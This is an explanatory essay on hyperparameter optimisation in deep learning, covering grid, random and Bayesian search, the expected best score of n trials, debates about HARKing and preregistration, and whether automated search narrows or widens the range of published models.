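# Hyperparameter Optimisation, Research Practice and the Diversity of Published Deep Learning Models

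## How hyperparameters are searched and what a tuning budget does to a score

Hyperparameter optimisation (HPO) is the automatic choice of the settings that govern how a machine learning model trains, such as how quickly it learns, how many layers it has and how heavily training penalises large weights. Deep learning researchers used to pick most of these by hand. Many now use a program that trains the model dozens or thousands of times and keeps the settings with the best score, and some let the program redesign the network too. Some researchers expect automated search to make published comparisons fairer, since every method gets the same stated treatment, while others think it turns research into score-chasing, where whoever can do the most runs wins. Researchers also disagree about whether search narrows the range of models that people explore and publish, by polishing designs that already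 work, or widens it, by reaching designs that nobody would have tried by hand. Judging either dispute requires knowing how the searches work and why the best score rises with more runs even when nothing else changes.

### The nested problem

Training a neural network adjusts its *weights*, which are numbers, often many millions of them. A *hyperparameter* is a setting that a person or a program fixes before training starts, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each weight moves in response to an error. A *configuration* is one complete choice of hyperparameter values, and the *search space* is the set of configurations that a search may try.

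A search space can contain a single hyperparameter, as in the example in Dive into Deep Learning's *What Is Hyperparameter Optimization?*, which searches for a learning rate between 0.0001 and 1, with each factor of ten in that range equally likely. Even a simple model can have several more. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) describes a linear classifier that labels a text as positive or negative and has seven: the shortest and longest runs of words to count, how to weight the counts, whether to drop very common words, which penalty to put on large weights, how strong to make it, and how precisely to solve for the weights before stopping. Deep networks add many more, some of which apply only when others take certain values. For example, the width of the fifth layer matters only if the network has at least five layers.

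A *trial* consists of training the model once with one configuration and scoring the result. The *tuning budget* is the number of trials, or the amount of computing, that a researcher uses to choose a configuration.

Researchers need to score a model on data it has not trained on, because a model adapts to its training examples and its score on them is too high. They hold some examples back as a *validation set* and compare configurations on it. Because they choose the winning configuration by its validation score, that score is also too high. They therefore keep a third portion, the *test set*, which should play no part in any choice and is used only to report the final result.

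In symbols, let λ stand for a configuration, Λ for the search space, D for the training data and V for the validation set. Write A(D, λ) for the model that comes out of training on D with configuration λ, and M for the function that measures a model's error. The problem is then

minimise f(λ) = M(A(D, λ), V) over all λ in Λ.

Hyperparameter search nests one optimisation inside another. The outer one chooses a configuration and the inner one trains the model to find its weights, so evaluating f for a single configuration requires a full training run.

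Training cannot choose the hyperparameters along with the weights. For example, training may add a penalty on large weights to the error it minimises. If it could also set the strength of the penalty, it would always choose the lowest value available, whatever the data, because any penalty increases the total. The penalty is meant to stop the model from fitting its training examples too closely, and only a score on other examples can show whether it does so.

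The outer problem is difficult for other reasons too. Nobody has a formula for f, so the usual method of following the slope downhill mostly can't be used. Some hyperparameters are continuous, some are whole numbers and some are choices between alternatives. The function is also noisy, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs with the same configuration give different scores. Evaluating it is slow, and Franceschi and colleagues put one training run of a standard image network, on a small benchmark and a modest cloud machine, at more than two hours. In practice, people usually look for a good configuration within their budget rather than the best one in the space.

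### Ways of searching

Manual tuning is the oldest method. A researcher trains the model, looks at the result, changes a setting or two on a hunch and trains again. This needs no special software, it teaches the researcher something about the model, and an experienced person can get far in a handful of trials. But it is very hard for anyone else to repeat. *Show Your Work* (Card, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) ranks it as the least reproducible search method, because different people make different decisions at each step.

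Grid search replaces the hunches with a list of a few values for each hyperparameter, and the researcher trains the model with every combination. Anyone can repeat the search, and all the trials can run at the same time. But the number of trials multiplies with each added hyperparameter. Four values for each of the linear classifier's seven hyperparameters would require 4⁷, or 16,384, trials.

In random search, the researcher specifies a range or distribution for each hyperparameter instead of a list of values. A program draws every value at random, trains a model, and repeats until the budget runs out. The advantage of random search needs more explaining than that of the other methods, because drawing values at random sounds like a step backwards.

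*Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) explains why random search can do better than grid search. Suppose there are two hyperparameters and enough compute for nine trials, and only one of the two, not known in advance, has much effect on the score. A three-by-three grid tries only three values of that hyperparameter, repeating each with three values of the other, while nine random trials try nine different values of it. With ten hyperparameters, two of which matter, the grid wastes far more, since nearly all its trials vary hyperparameters that make no difference.

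Random search's advantage over grid search depends on the score being sensitive to only a few hyperparameters, a property that Bergstra and Bengio call *low effective dimensionality*. They tested small neural networks with seven hyperparameters on eight image-classification data sets, and found that between one and four of the seven mattered on any given data set. The learning rate always mattered, but the others that mattered changed from one data set to the next, so no researcher could have designed a well-aimed grid in advance. Random searches of eight trials matched or beat earlier grid searches that had averaged 100. Grid search is still sensible when there are only one or two hyperparameters in total.

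A short calculation gives the number of random trials that a search needs. Call the best 5% of the search space the target. One random trial misses it with probability 0.95, and 60 independent trials all miss it with probability 0.95⁶⁰, which is about 0.046. So the chance that at least one of them lands in the target is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

This formula does not depend on the number of hyperparameters, and 60 trials has become a popular rule of thumb. However, those trials are meant only to find a configuration in the best 5% of the space the researcher chose, and if that space is poor, its best 5% will be poor too. A configuration in the best 5% is also not necessarily close to the best one, because the really good region may be much smaller than that. Franceschi and colleagues give an example in which a good result needs several hyperparameters each to fall in the correct half of its range.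 With three such hyperparameters, the good region is an eighth of the space, and 23 trials find it with 95% probability. With ten, it is 1/1,024 of the space, and reaching the same probability takes more than 3,000 trials.

Random points also clump. If a space with two hyperparameters is divided into quarters and four points are drawn at random, the chance of getting one in each quarter is only about 9%. *Quasi-random* search uses number sequences that spread the points more evenly, and otherwise works in the same way. Google's *Quasi-random search*, part of the company's tuning guide, notes that with any method that ignores earlier results, the number of trials run at once makes no statistical difference.

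Bayesian optimisation does use earlier results. It begins with a few random trials and fits a *surrogate model* to them, a cheap statistical model that predicts, for any untried configuration, both the likely score and how uncertain that prediction is. A formula known as the *acquisition function* then rates the untried configurations, the program trains the one with the highest rating, adds the new score to the record, refits the surrogate and goes round again. Bischl, Binder and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization*, set out the most popular rating, *expected improvement*. This is the amount by which a configuration can be expected to beat the best one so far, where falling short counts as zero. If the lowest error so far is c, and the surrogate predicts an error of m with standard deviation s, then

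expected improvement = (c − m) Φ(z) + s φ(z), with z = (c − m)/s,

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal curve.

Suppose the best error so far is 10%. One candidate is close to configurations that have already done well, and the surrogate predicts an error of 9.8% for it, give or take 0.1. Another is in unexplored territory, with a prediction of 10.5%, give or take 2. The first has an expected improvement of 0.20 points and the second 0.57, so the program trains the second, although its predicted error is worse. A poor result would leave the best error at 10%. As trials accumulate and the uncertainty shrinks, the same formula favours safer candidates. One drawback of this method is that each trial has to wait for the ones before it or proceed without their results. Another is that the usual surrogate, a Gaussian process, tends to get worse beyond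 roughly ten hyperparameters.

All these methods can save computation by stopping weak trials early. The standard procedure, *successive halving*, starts many configurations on short runs and repeatedly gives the better half longer ones. For example, eight configurations might each get one pass through the training data, the best four get two passes, the best two get four, and the last one gets eight. Each round takes eight passes, for a total of 32, compared with 64 for training every configuration in full. The risk is dropping a configuration that lags at first but would have won in the end. *Hyperband* reduces this risk by repeating the procedure with different trade-offs between the number of configurations and the length of their first runs. In this example, it runs four groups, which start with eight, six, four and four configurations, and trains every configuration in the last group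 in full.

Architecture search also tunes the structure of the network, choosing the types of layer, their sizes and the connections between them. In Barret Zoph and Quoc Le's 2017 version, a second neural network, the *controller*, generates a description of a candidate network. A program builds and trains the candidate, and the candidate's validation score is the reward used to train the controller to generate better descriptions. Other versions use evolution, altering and recombining the best designs found so far. In both approaches, people choose the parts from which candidates can be built.

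A *research agent* is a language model that proposes a change to the training code, runs the experiment, reads the score and repeats. It doesn't need a predefined search space because it can try any change that it can write in code.

### The expected best of n trials

Researchers usually report the best score from a hyperparameter search. That score depends partly on the method and partly on the number of trials, and probability theory can separate the two effects.

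Suppose the trials are independent, as they are in random search, and let F(x) be the probability that a single trial scores x or less. The best of n trials scores x or less only if every one of them does, and by independence the probability of that is F(x) multiplied by itself n times, or F(x)ⁿ. So the best score has a distribution of its own, and its average is

E[best of n] = ∫ x d(F(x)ⁿ).

The integral averages the possible scores x, each weighted by how much F(x)ⁿ rises there. A larger n shifts the weight towards higher scores. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018) show in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* that if scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral simplifies to μ + σcₙ, where cₙ depends only on n.

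Take a method whose scores are normal with mean 90 and standard deviation 1.

| Trials | Constant cₙ | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90.0 |
| 5 | 1.163 | 91.2 |
| 10 | 1.539 | 91.5 |
| 100 | 2.508 | 92.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.241 | 93.2 |

The method is the same in every row. A team that runs 100 trials can expect to report a score one point higher than a team that runs ten, and two and a half points higher than a team that trains the model once. Each tenfold increase in the budget raises the expected score by less than the one before, but the score keeps rising.

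Whether the extra points are real depends on where the spread in the scores comes from. If it comes from the configurations, some of which suit the task better, the winner of 100 trials is a better model. If it comes from luck, such as a fortunate set of starting weights or a validation set that happens to suit one model, the gain vanishes on fresh data. Bajgar and colleagues account for this by adding a factor ρ, the correlation between validation and test scores. When researchers choose the winner on the validation set and report its score on the test set, the expected score becomes μ + ρσcₙ, where μ and σ now describe the test scores. In the example above, the best of 100 trials averages 92.5 on the test set if the correlation is perfect, about 91.3 if it is one half, and 90 if there is none. For a reading-comprehension model, Bajgar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 when the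 hyperparameters varied at random. When they kept the hyperparameters fixed, so that runs differed only by luck, they found correlations of 0.10 and 0.18 for the two models they tried.

The winner of a comparison can change with the tuning budget, because a method's best score depends on the spread of its scores as well as their average. Suppose method A has mean 90 and standard deviation 1, as before, and method B has mean 89 and standard deviation 2. After one trial each, A leads by a point on average. From four trials on, B has the higher expected best score, and at ten trials it leads by 92.1 to 91.5. Both comparisons are correct, but the first applies to a researcher who can run only one trial and the second to a researcher who can run ten. Card and colleagues found a similar reversal when they gave 50 random trials each to logistic regression, a simple linear method, and a convolutional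 neural network on the task of grading the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected best score below ten trials, and the network had the higher one above that.

Their remedy is to publish the whole curve of expected best score against number of trials. This needs no further experiments, since the scores from a single random search are enough to estimate F. If the search produced B scores, the estimator sorts them from worst to best and gives the j-th the weight (j/B)ⁿ − ((j − 1)/B)ⁿ; the weighted sum estimates the expected best of n. This estimate is slightly too low on average for any n above one, as *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved. The formula in effect draws n scores from the pool of B with replacement, so the same score can turn up twice, leaving fewer than n different scores to choose the best from. Averaging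 the best score over every possible group of n different trials removes the bias, but the corrected estimate varies more from one search to another, so it is not clearly an improvement. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compared the estimators and found that the unbiased one more often led to the wrong conclusion about which of two models was better.

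Real scores are seldom normally distributed, which changes the numbers in the table but not their direction. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and in many searches most configurations score close to a ceiling, with a tail of much worse ones. For the reading-comprehension model that Bajgar and colleagues tested, the expected best score rose from 61.3% with one random trial to 63.3% with five, but only to 63.5% with twenty. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) offers a better guide than the normal curve for large budgets. It proves that, under certain regularity conditions, the best validation scores from random search converge to one family of distributions, whatever the model. Fitting that family to a finished search gives estimates of how much additional trials would improve the score, how many hyperparameters effectively matter, and how much of the spread comes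 from random seeds.

The independence assumption is harder to drop. In manual tuning, Bayesian optimisation and research agents, each trial depends on the ones before it, so F(x)ⁿ no longer gives the distribution of the best score. The best score so far still cannot fall with more trials, but readers lose the simple formula for converting a result from one budget to another.

### A short history

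Most of these ideas are older than deep learning. Statisticians knew the grid as *factorial design*, which Ronald Fisher described in the 1930s as a way of planning experiments. Random search appeared in the 1950s as a general method for optimising functions, and Bayesian optimisation in the 1970s. Machine learning researchers went on tuning by hand, or by hand and grid together, for decades afterwards. According to Bergstra and Bengio, they did so because manual tuning has no technical overhead and gives the researcher some insight, while a grid is easy to program and to spread over many computers. There was also little point in automating the search when a researcher could run only a few trials, because people tune well under those conditions.

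Cheaper computing changed that. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, from 2011, argued that computer clusters and graphics processors now allowed enough trials for algorithms to tune hyperparameters better than people, and tested two sequential methods based on expected improvement. Two papers from 2012 then brought the subject to a wide audience. Bergstra and Bengio argued for random search, while Jasper Snoek, Hugo Larochelle and Ryan Adams used Bayesian optimisation to tune a small image-recognition network and improved on a human expert's settings. A few years later, DeepMind used Bayesian optimisation to tune its Go-playing program AlphaGo, which raised its win rate against its earlier version from 50% to 66.5%. Researchers began using successive halving to tune neural networks in 2016, and Hyperband followed.

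Zoph and Le's 2017 paper made architecture search a field of its own. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, set a language-model agent to work on the training code of a small language model, and it ran 700 experiments in two days. Kahn (2026) writes in *The Karpathy Loop* that the method needs only one file the agent may edit, one metric to improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment. Some critics saw the method as a rediscovery of the automated tuning that large laboratories had been doing for years. But those older systems mostly choose what to try next by random variation or evolutionary rules, whereas an agent can read research papers and form its own hypotheses.

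## Two views of what automated search does to research practice

The ranking of two methods can change with the tuning budget, so a reader who sees one beat the other needs to know how much tuning each received. Bergstra, Yamins and Cox (2012) wrote in *Making a Science of Model Search* that it is sometimes difficult to know whether a technique is "genuinely better, or simply better tuned". They proposed having a program do the tuning instead of the researcher. Critics of score-driven research start from the same difficulty, but they fear that making it easier to try things out leaves researchers with even less reason to ask why anything should work.

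### The case for a search that anyone can rerun

According to Bergstra and colleagues, the question "how good is this model on that dataset?" has no answer as it stands. An earlier study had taken one family of vision models and, by changing only the hyperparameters, obtained scores ranging from chance level to the best then known. In their view, a researcher can instead measure the quality of the best configuration that a particular search procedure typically finds in a given time. If they are right, the search is part of the experiment, and a paper that doesn't describe it omits part of its method.

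Manual tuning is hard to describe in a paper. *Hyperparameter Optimization and Boosting for Classifying Facial Expressions* (2013) attributes this to the opinions a researcher forms while tuning about what a good model for the task looks like. These opinions steer every later choice but stay in the researcher's head. Many experts accept this difficulty because they think their own searching is efficient, but Bischl and colleagues call human trial and error slow, error-prone and often somewhat biased. Franceschi and colleagues add that someone who studies the result of every trial can unintentionally exploit accidental patterns in the validation set, though a program that learns from earlier trials can do that too.

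Automated search is most useful for comparing a new method with an old one. Suppose a researcher has spent months developing method X, and has learned which settings suit it, before comparing it with the older method Y. A fair comparison would show how the same researcher would have tuned Y without first learning to tune X. Bergstra and colleagues point out that no human can run that experiment, because a person can't unlearn what they know about X. A program can start both searches from scratch and give each the same number of trials.

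Bergstra and colleagues backed their argument with a single search space that covered a broad class of image classifiers. It had more than 200 hyperparameters, some of which decided whether whole processing steps ran. On the task of judging whether two photographs show the same face, a sequential search that learned from its earlier trials needed fewer than 200 of them to pass the best validation score from 2,000 random trials. Its best configuration scored 84.5% on the test data, against 79.2% for the random search. An older and much larger random search had already reached 84.1%, so the gain over earlier work was mostly a saving in trials. On a second task, identifying 83 celebrities, the program reached 86.5%, against 85.2% for the best earlier result. Bergstra and colleagues also released the software so that other groups could repeat the whole search.

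A reader can check such a search only if the paper describes it. Franceschi and colleagues ask researchers to publish the search algorithm, the resources they gave it and the search space. In 2021, Bischl and colleagues found that the more sophisticated search methods were still less widely used than they could be. They suggested that potential users find the methods opaque, doubt that the gain will justify the time, lack guidance on choosing among them, and have trouble defining a suitable search space.

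### How much the person doing the tuning matters

The case for automation assumes that a model's score depends on who tuned it. Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Black Magic in Deep Learning* by having 31 people each tune the same small image-recognition network. Everyone had the same photographs of ten kinds of object (13,000 for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing), the same hardware, the same random seed and a limit of two hours. The experimenters withheld the names of the network and the data set so that nobody could use known good settings.

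Participants controlled 15 hyperparameters. They had to choose four themselves: the number of passes through the data, the number of images per training step, the loss function and the training algorithm. The other 11 had common default values. Participants saw the validation accuracy after each run and could cancel a run that looked unpromising. At the end, the experimenters retrained each person's chosen configuration ten times with different random seeds and measured its accuracy on the test set.

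The participants tried 463 configurations, about 15 each. Their final accuracy averaged 55.9%, with a spread of 26.3 points on either side. The rank correlation between months of deep learning experience and final accuracy was 0.60, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical orderings. More experienced participants also needed fewer attempts to reach a given accuracy. Even among the 11 participants with more than nine months' experience, final accuracy could differ by 5 points. For comparison, Bergstra and colleagues' program beat the previous best on the celebrity faces by 1.3 points.

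Some of the skill came down to a simple rule, which was to leave the defaults alone at first. Most of the experienced participants started with every optional hyperparameter at its default and adjusted from there. Novices began changing the optional settings straight away and, by their own account, mostly guessed. All the participants who started from the defaults finished above 50%. That such a simple rule helped should encourage anyone who hopes to write tuning down as a procedure.

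The evidence has limits, most of which Anand and colleagues state themselves. The study covered 31 people, one network and one data set, and used months of experience as a rough stand-in for skill. They also report significant differences between novices, people with some experience and experts, but the test they used compares how widely scores spread within each group, so the correlation is better evidence that experience raises accuracy. The study shows that scores depend on who does the tuning, but because it compared people only with each other, it does not show that a program with the same two hours would have done better. The experimenters did train 320 random configurations, which averaged 41.8%, but a random search keeps its best trial, so its result would have been higher.

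Both camps would welcome their advice. They want researchers to tune a baseline with as much effort as the new model and to publish the settings, and reviewers to put less weight on better scores.

### Trial and error with the hypothesis added afterwards

Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019), in *HARK Side of Deep Learning*, object to explaining improvements only after finding them, which can happen with both manual and automated tuning. They describe a practice jokingly called *grad student descent*, after gradient descent, the standard way of training a network. A research group asks several graduate students to find a better model. The students start from an existing model, measure its performance and try modifications without a sound hypothesis. When a modification brings a marginal gain, they make more changes of the same kind until they have a publishable result, and then somebody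 comes up with an explanation.

The "HARK" in the title stands for *hypothesising after the results are known*, which means presenting such a hypothesis as if it had come first. An explanation fitted to a result will agree with that result whether or not it is true, so the experiment could not have counted against it. Readers then come to believe that a design works for a certain reason, and build on that reason, when the experiments established at most that the design scored well. Gencoglu and colleagues add that the students repeatedly use the same limited data, often without a final check on unused data. The field also rarely publishes failures, so other groups waste effort on ideas that somebody has already found do not work.

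They accept that automated search finds better models than manual engineering does and could free researchers for work that needs more thought. But search methods have grown complicated, which makes it harder to tell which part of a winning design produces the gain. Many papers also lack *ablation studies*, in which researchers remove a system's components one at a time to see what each contributes. For these reasons they call automated machine learning "a dangerous ground for HARKing".

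Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, had made the complaint about unexplained gains a year earlier. Papers often propose several changes and report only their combined gain, when just one of the changes may be responsible, and sometimes none is. Lipton and Steinhardt cite improvements in language modelling that authors had credited to new architectures and that later work traced to better tuning. They think peer review encourages this, because reviewers prize technical novelty and authors respond by emphasising complicated models.

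They do not object to tuning itself, and write that in the language-modelling case the field might have gained more from the details of the tuning than from the architectures that distracted attention from it. They also do not treat ablation as a cure, since it is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. One study they admire found that 73% of the questions on a reading comprehension test could be answered from a single sentence, while only 2% needed several. That finding helps readers interpret every score on the test, and no search for a higher score would have revealed it.

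Some researchers defend the competition for scores. In his 2025 lecture slides *Reality Checks*, Kyunghyun Cho credits leaderboard chasing with tremendous progress in machine learning. In Cho's ideal case, a research community agrees on a few benchmark tasks. A researcher then forms a hypothesis about how to improve an algorithm, tunes the hyperparameters on a validation set to give the hypothesis its best chance, and only then tests the tuned version on the benchmark. Grad student descent may involve the same training runs, but the researcher forms the hypothesis afterwards. The finished paper usually looks the same either way, so critics want a record from before the experiments.

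### Judging the plan before the results

Gencoglu and colleagues propose *results-blind* review. Researchers submit a clear hypothesis and an experimental design, and reviewers assess them and suggest improvements. Once the reviewers accept the paper, the researchers run the experiments, and the paper appears with a full discussion whatever the outcome. A higher score no longer helps a paper get accepted, so researchers gain nothing by inventing a hypothesis to fit one. Gencoglu and colleagues concede that the scheme would not suit every paper, mostly because good reviewers are scarce.

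*Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023), the record of a meeting on research into search engines and similar systems, uses "results-blind" differently, only for a finished study whose results the reviewers cannot yet see. It calls a study a *registered report* if reviewers accept the plan before the researchers collect data, which is closer to the scheme of Gencoglu and colleagues. The difference matters for tuning because a team with a finished study may already have tried a hundred variants and kept one, and hiding the final score from reviewers does not reveal the other 99.

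Machine learning has tried the stricter version on a small scale. After a first attempt in computer vision in 2019, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) organised *The pre-registration experiment*, a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers judged protocols before any results existed. PMLR published the papers as *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, and NeurIPS hosted a second round in 2021. In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) saw no sign that such workshops had changed how people work.

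Their paper, a dialogue between two invented philosophers, gives some of the better reasons why. Much useful research begins without a hypothesis, because the researcher wants to see how a model behaves, and a rule that rewards registered predictions would push students towards safe questions. It is also unclear when researchers should register. A medical trial can register its plan before the first patient receives treatment, but most language researchers work with public data sets, and nothing stops them from running the experiment first and registering its result as a prediction. Requiring registration before the data existed would limit each data set to one registered study.

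One of the philosophers defends HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known) with an example. Ann and Bob both expect technique R2 to beat its rivals, but R1 beats it on three data sets. Ann reports that R1 is better and implies that she expected it. Bob searches for other data sets until he has three on which R2 wins. Ann's readers learn something true even though she misreports what she expected, while Bob sticks to his hypothesis and misleads his readers. The other philosopher replies that Ann should be free to relabel her work as exploratory, which seems to me the right rule for tuning too.

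 TBD

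## Two views of whether search narrows or widens the range of models

Automated tuning may also influence which models researchers work on. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, worry that the field is settling too early on deep learning and neglecting the alternatives. Bergstra and colleagues wanted researchers to routinely test modelling ideas by automated search, so that an idea's success would not depend on someone's skill at tuning it. The two sides often mean different things by diversity, and a search can increase it in one sense while reducing it in another.

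### Three things called diversity

*Search diversity* is how much the designs tried differ within one search or across several. A thousand trials that vary only the learning rate of one network have almost none. *Field diversity* is how varied the methods in the published literature are. "Diversity" can also refer to how models behave in everyday use. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) discuss the case in which everyone uses the same algorithm for a certain type of decision. If all employers screened applicants with one program, anyone it rejected would be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that critics have overstated the harm, though they accept that several algorithms supply more information than one of the same quality.

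None of these kinds of diversity guarantees the others. A search can try a hundred kinds of network and still lead to a paper about only one. Equally accurate models can make different predictions about the same person, but according to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), standard training often doesn't produce such differences unless someone aims for them.

Similarity in behaviour is also hard to measure, because models that are usually right will often agree. If two models each answer 80% of questions correctly and their successes are independent, both will be right or both wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the questions. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model gets 60% of the rest, they will match on 76% of the questions even though only the difficulty of the questions links their answers. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026)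 argues for this reason that any finding of too much agreement depends on what the researcher counts as independence and which models and questions are included.

### Variety, balance and distance

Stirling, a science policy researcher, set out the most useful scheme for measuring diversity in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (2007). It has three parts. *Variety* is the number of kinds, *balance* is how evenly the items are spread over them, and *disparity*, or distance, is how different the kinds are. All three matter. Twenty species of beetle make a less diverse community than fewer species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals, and an electricity supply that gets 90% of its power from one source is not very diverse even if its other sources are very different from it.

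Stirling combines the three properties in one formula. Let pᵢ be the share of items that belong to kind i, and let dᵢⱼ be the distance between kinds i and j. Then

D = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ,

where the sum runs once over every pair of different kinds. Twice D is the average distance between two items drawn at random (putting the first back before drawing the second).

Suppose there are three literatures of 100 papers each. Their subjects are transformers, the networks behind current language models; convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image; and tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees and are not neural networks. Suppose also that the distance between transformers and convolutional networks is 0.4, the distance from either to tree ensembles is 1, and the distance between two variants of the transformer is 0.1.

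| Papers | Kinds | D |
|---|---|---|
| 50 on transformers, 30 on convolutional networks, 20 on tree ensembles | 3 | 0.22 |
| 90 on transformers, 5 on convolutional networks, 5 on tree ensembles | 3 | 0.07 |
| 25 on each of four variants of the transformer | 4 | 0.04 |

For the first row, the sum is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.22. The last literature has the most kinds and a perfectly even spread, but has the lowest D because its kinds are so alike. This result depends on the distances, which somebody has to choose. If every pair of kinds were 1 apart, the last literature would have the highest D, at 0.375, followed by the first at 0.31. Stirling therefore offers the formula as a way to see how such judgements change the result, and doubts that any single index could settle the matter.

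The economist Martin Weitzman devised a measure that groups the kinds into a family tree and adds up the distances along its branches, deliberately ignoring how many items each kind has. It would give the first two literatures the same score. Klinger and colleagues point out that a field can look very diverse on this measure if nearly everybody works on one thing and a few people work on very different things. They use it alongside measures of balance and a version of Stirling's formula. The same formulas work for a search if p is the share of trials that each kind of design receives.

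### How search could narrow the range

In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) make the broadest complaint about narrowing. They describe two waves of unification in machine learning. Around 2015, deep learning pushed other general-purpose methods to the edge of the field. Transformers then replaced the separate kinds of network that researchers had used for text and for images. One advantage is that researchers who work on images now find papers about language much easier to read. But physicists have a reason to expect unified theories to succeed, since all matter consists of the same few particles, and Fishman and Hancox-Li find little similar reason in machine learning. A likeness between artificial networks and the brain might have supplied one, but the transformer's designers did not have biology in mind. Fishman and Hancox-Li also suggest that transformers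 may have overtaken convolutional networks on images because of *path dependence*, in which an early lead attracts the work that extends it.

They do not blame automated search for these developments. Other researchers, however, have described several ways in which search could contribute.

A search can only return designs that its search space contains. A search over transformer layers will return only transformers, however long it runs. A survey of the field, *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), warned that building prior knowledge into the space speeds up the search but may keep it from finding new building blocks. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) went further and asked whether the algorithms had discovered anything new or owed their success to the people who designed the space. Even a search that finds nothing new gives the familiar family of models more tuning, while methods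 outside the space get none from it.

Established methods also start with better settings. *Residual Matrix Transformers* (2025), which proposes a variant of the transformer, describes the usual settings for standard transformers as the product of years of tuning by the whole community. A new design has not had that tuning, so its inventor often borrows settings that suited another design. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open language models, calls it a *parameterization lottery* when an idea wins because it happens to suit the existing settings.

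Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Architecture-aware Scaling of Hyperparameters*, measured how much a shared recipe can distort a comparison. They worked with a public benchmark that records the accuracy of 15,625 small image networks. Its makers had trained all of them with one learning rate and one scheme for setting the starting weights, because tuning each network separately would have cost too much. Chen and colleagues worked out how the learning rate ought to change with the shape of a network. If L is the number of layers along one route from input to output, their rule makes the learning rate proportional to

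1 / √(sum of L³ over all routes).

Since √(4³) = 8, a network with a single route through four layers should use one eighth of the learning rate of a network with a single route through one layer, so no single learning rate can suit both.

They then retrained a random sample of the networks with a learning rate and starting weights fitted to each one. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.44, 1.24 and 2.09 percentage points on the three sets of images. The ranking changed most near the top, and the gaps between networks shrank. Some of the recorded differences had evidently come from how well each design suited the shared recipe. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is limited because they derived it from the start of training and it does not account for normalisation layers, which many networks use to keep their internal values in a steady range. Their experiment also does not show that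 the shared recipe favoured conventional designs in particular, which the argument about narrowing requires.

Unequal budgets can do more damage than an unsuitable recipe. Suppose that an older method's scores are normally distributed with mean 90 and standard deviation 1, and that a new method's scores have mean 90.5 and the same spread, so the new method is half a point better at any equal budget. The new method gets five trials, while the older one has had 50. By the formula for the expected best of n trials, the new method reaches 90.5 + 1.16 = 91.7 and the older one reaches 90 + 2.25 = 92.2, so the better method loses by about half a point. It needs 16 trials to overtake the older method's 50. If the older method's settings reflected the equivalent of 1,000 trials over the years, the new method would still be behind after 100 trials, at 93.0 against 93.2. Whenever the older method came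 out ahead, a reviewer who saw only the scores would reject the new one.

Because trials are expensive, funding is also a factor. Klinger and colleagues argue that a technology with high fixed costs tends to favour large organisations, which can spread the costs over many products, and that companies have less reason than universities to maintain alternatives. They cite earlier work on a "compute divide" that separates large companies and their elite university partners from everybody else. Individual researchers also have little incentive to maintain alternatives. Continuing to develop a second-best method protects the field in case the leading one disappoints, but the person who does the work gets little of the benefit, so most people work on the leading method. In EleutherAI's view, the expense of tuning makes it artificially hard for new techniques to displace established training recipes.

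Selecting models by score can also narrow their range. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports Koch and Peterson's observation that several families of methods faded quickly after the deep learning boom of about 2014. They attribute this partly to benchmarks that suit deep learning, where scores rise reliably with scale. If researchers can publish in the best venues only by beating the top score, they write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) uses their term for the result, "epistemic monoculture". Gencoglu and colleagues add that the reluctance to publish failures has the same effect, since a radical idea is more likely to fail than a small adjustment to something that works. A program that keeps whatever scores highest will likewise discard a design that is slightly less accurate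 but easier to understand or cheaper to run, unless a person has included those qualities in the score.

### How search could widen the range

Most people who expect search to widen the range of models accept that unfamiliar methods suffer from poor tuning. They see automation as the cure, because a program needs a range of values for each setting but no experience with the method. *Residual Matrix Transformers* is a small example, in which the researchers tried 100 random configurations each for their own design and the standard transformer, to reduce the advantage that the standard one gets from its history.

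Most groups cannot tune a large model 100 times, so EleutherAI recommends *maximal update parameterization*, which lets researchers find good settings on a small model and copy them to a large one. Each layer in a network adds up contributions from all its inputs, so the same learning rate changes a layer's output more in a wider network, and the best learning rate for a small model is too high for a large one. The method corrects for this, mainly by dividing the learning rate and the variance of the starting weights in the hidden layers by the factor by which the width has grown. The best settings then stay roughly the same at every width. In the best-known demonstration, Greg Yang and colleagues ran 200 random trials on a model with 40 million parameters and transferred the winning settings to one with 6.7 billion, which performed about as well as a version of GPT-3 with nearly twice as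 many parameters. Each trial used a model less than 1% of the size of the final one, which puts a proper search within reach of many more groups. The demonstration used the most established architecture, so it shows that tuning can take little compute but not that researchers will use the savings to try new designs.

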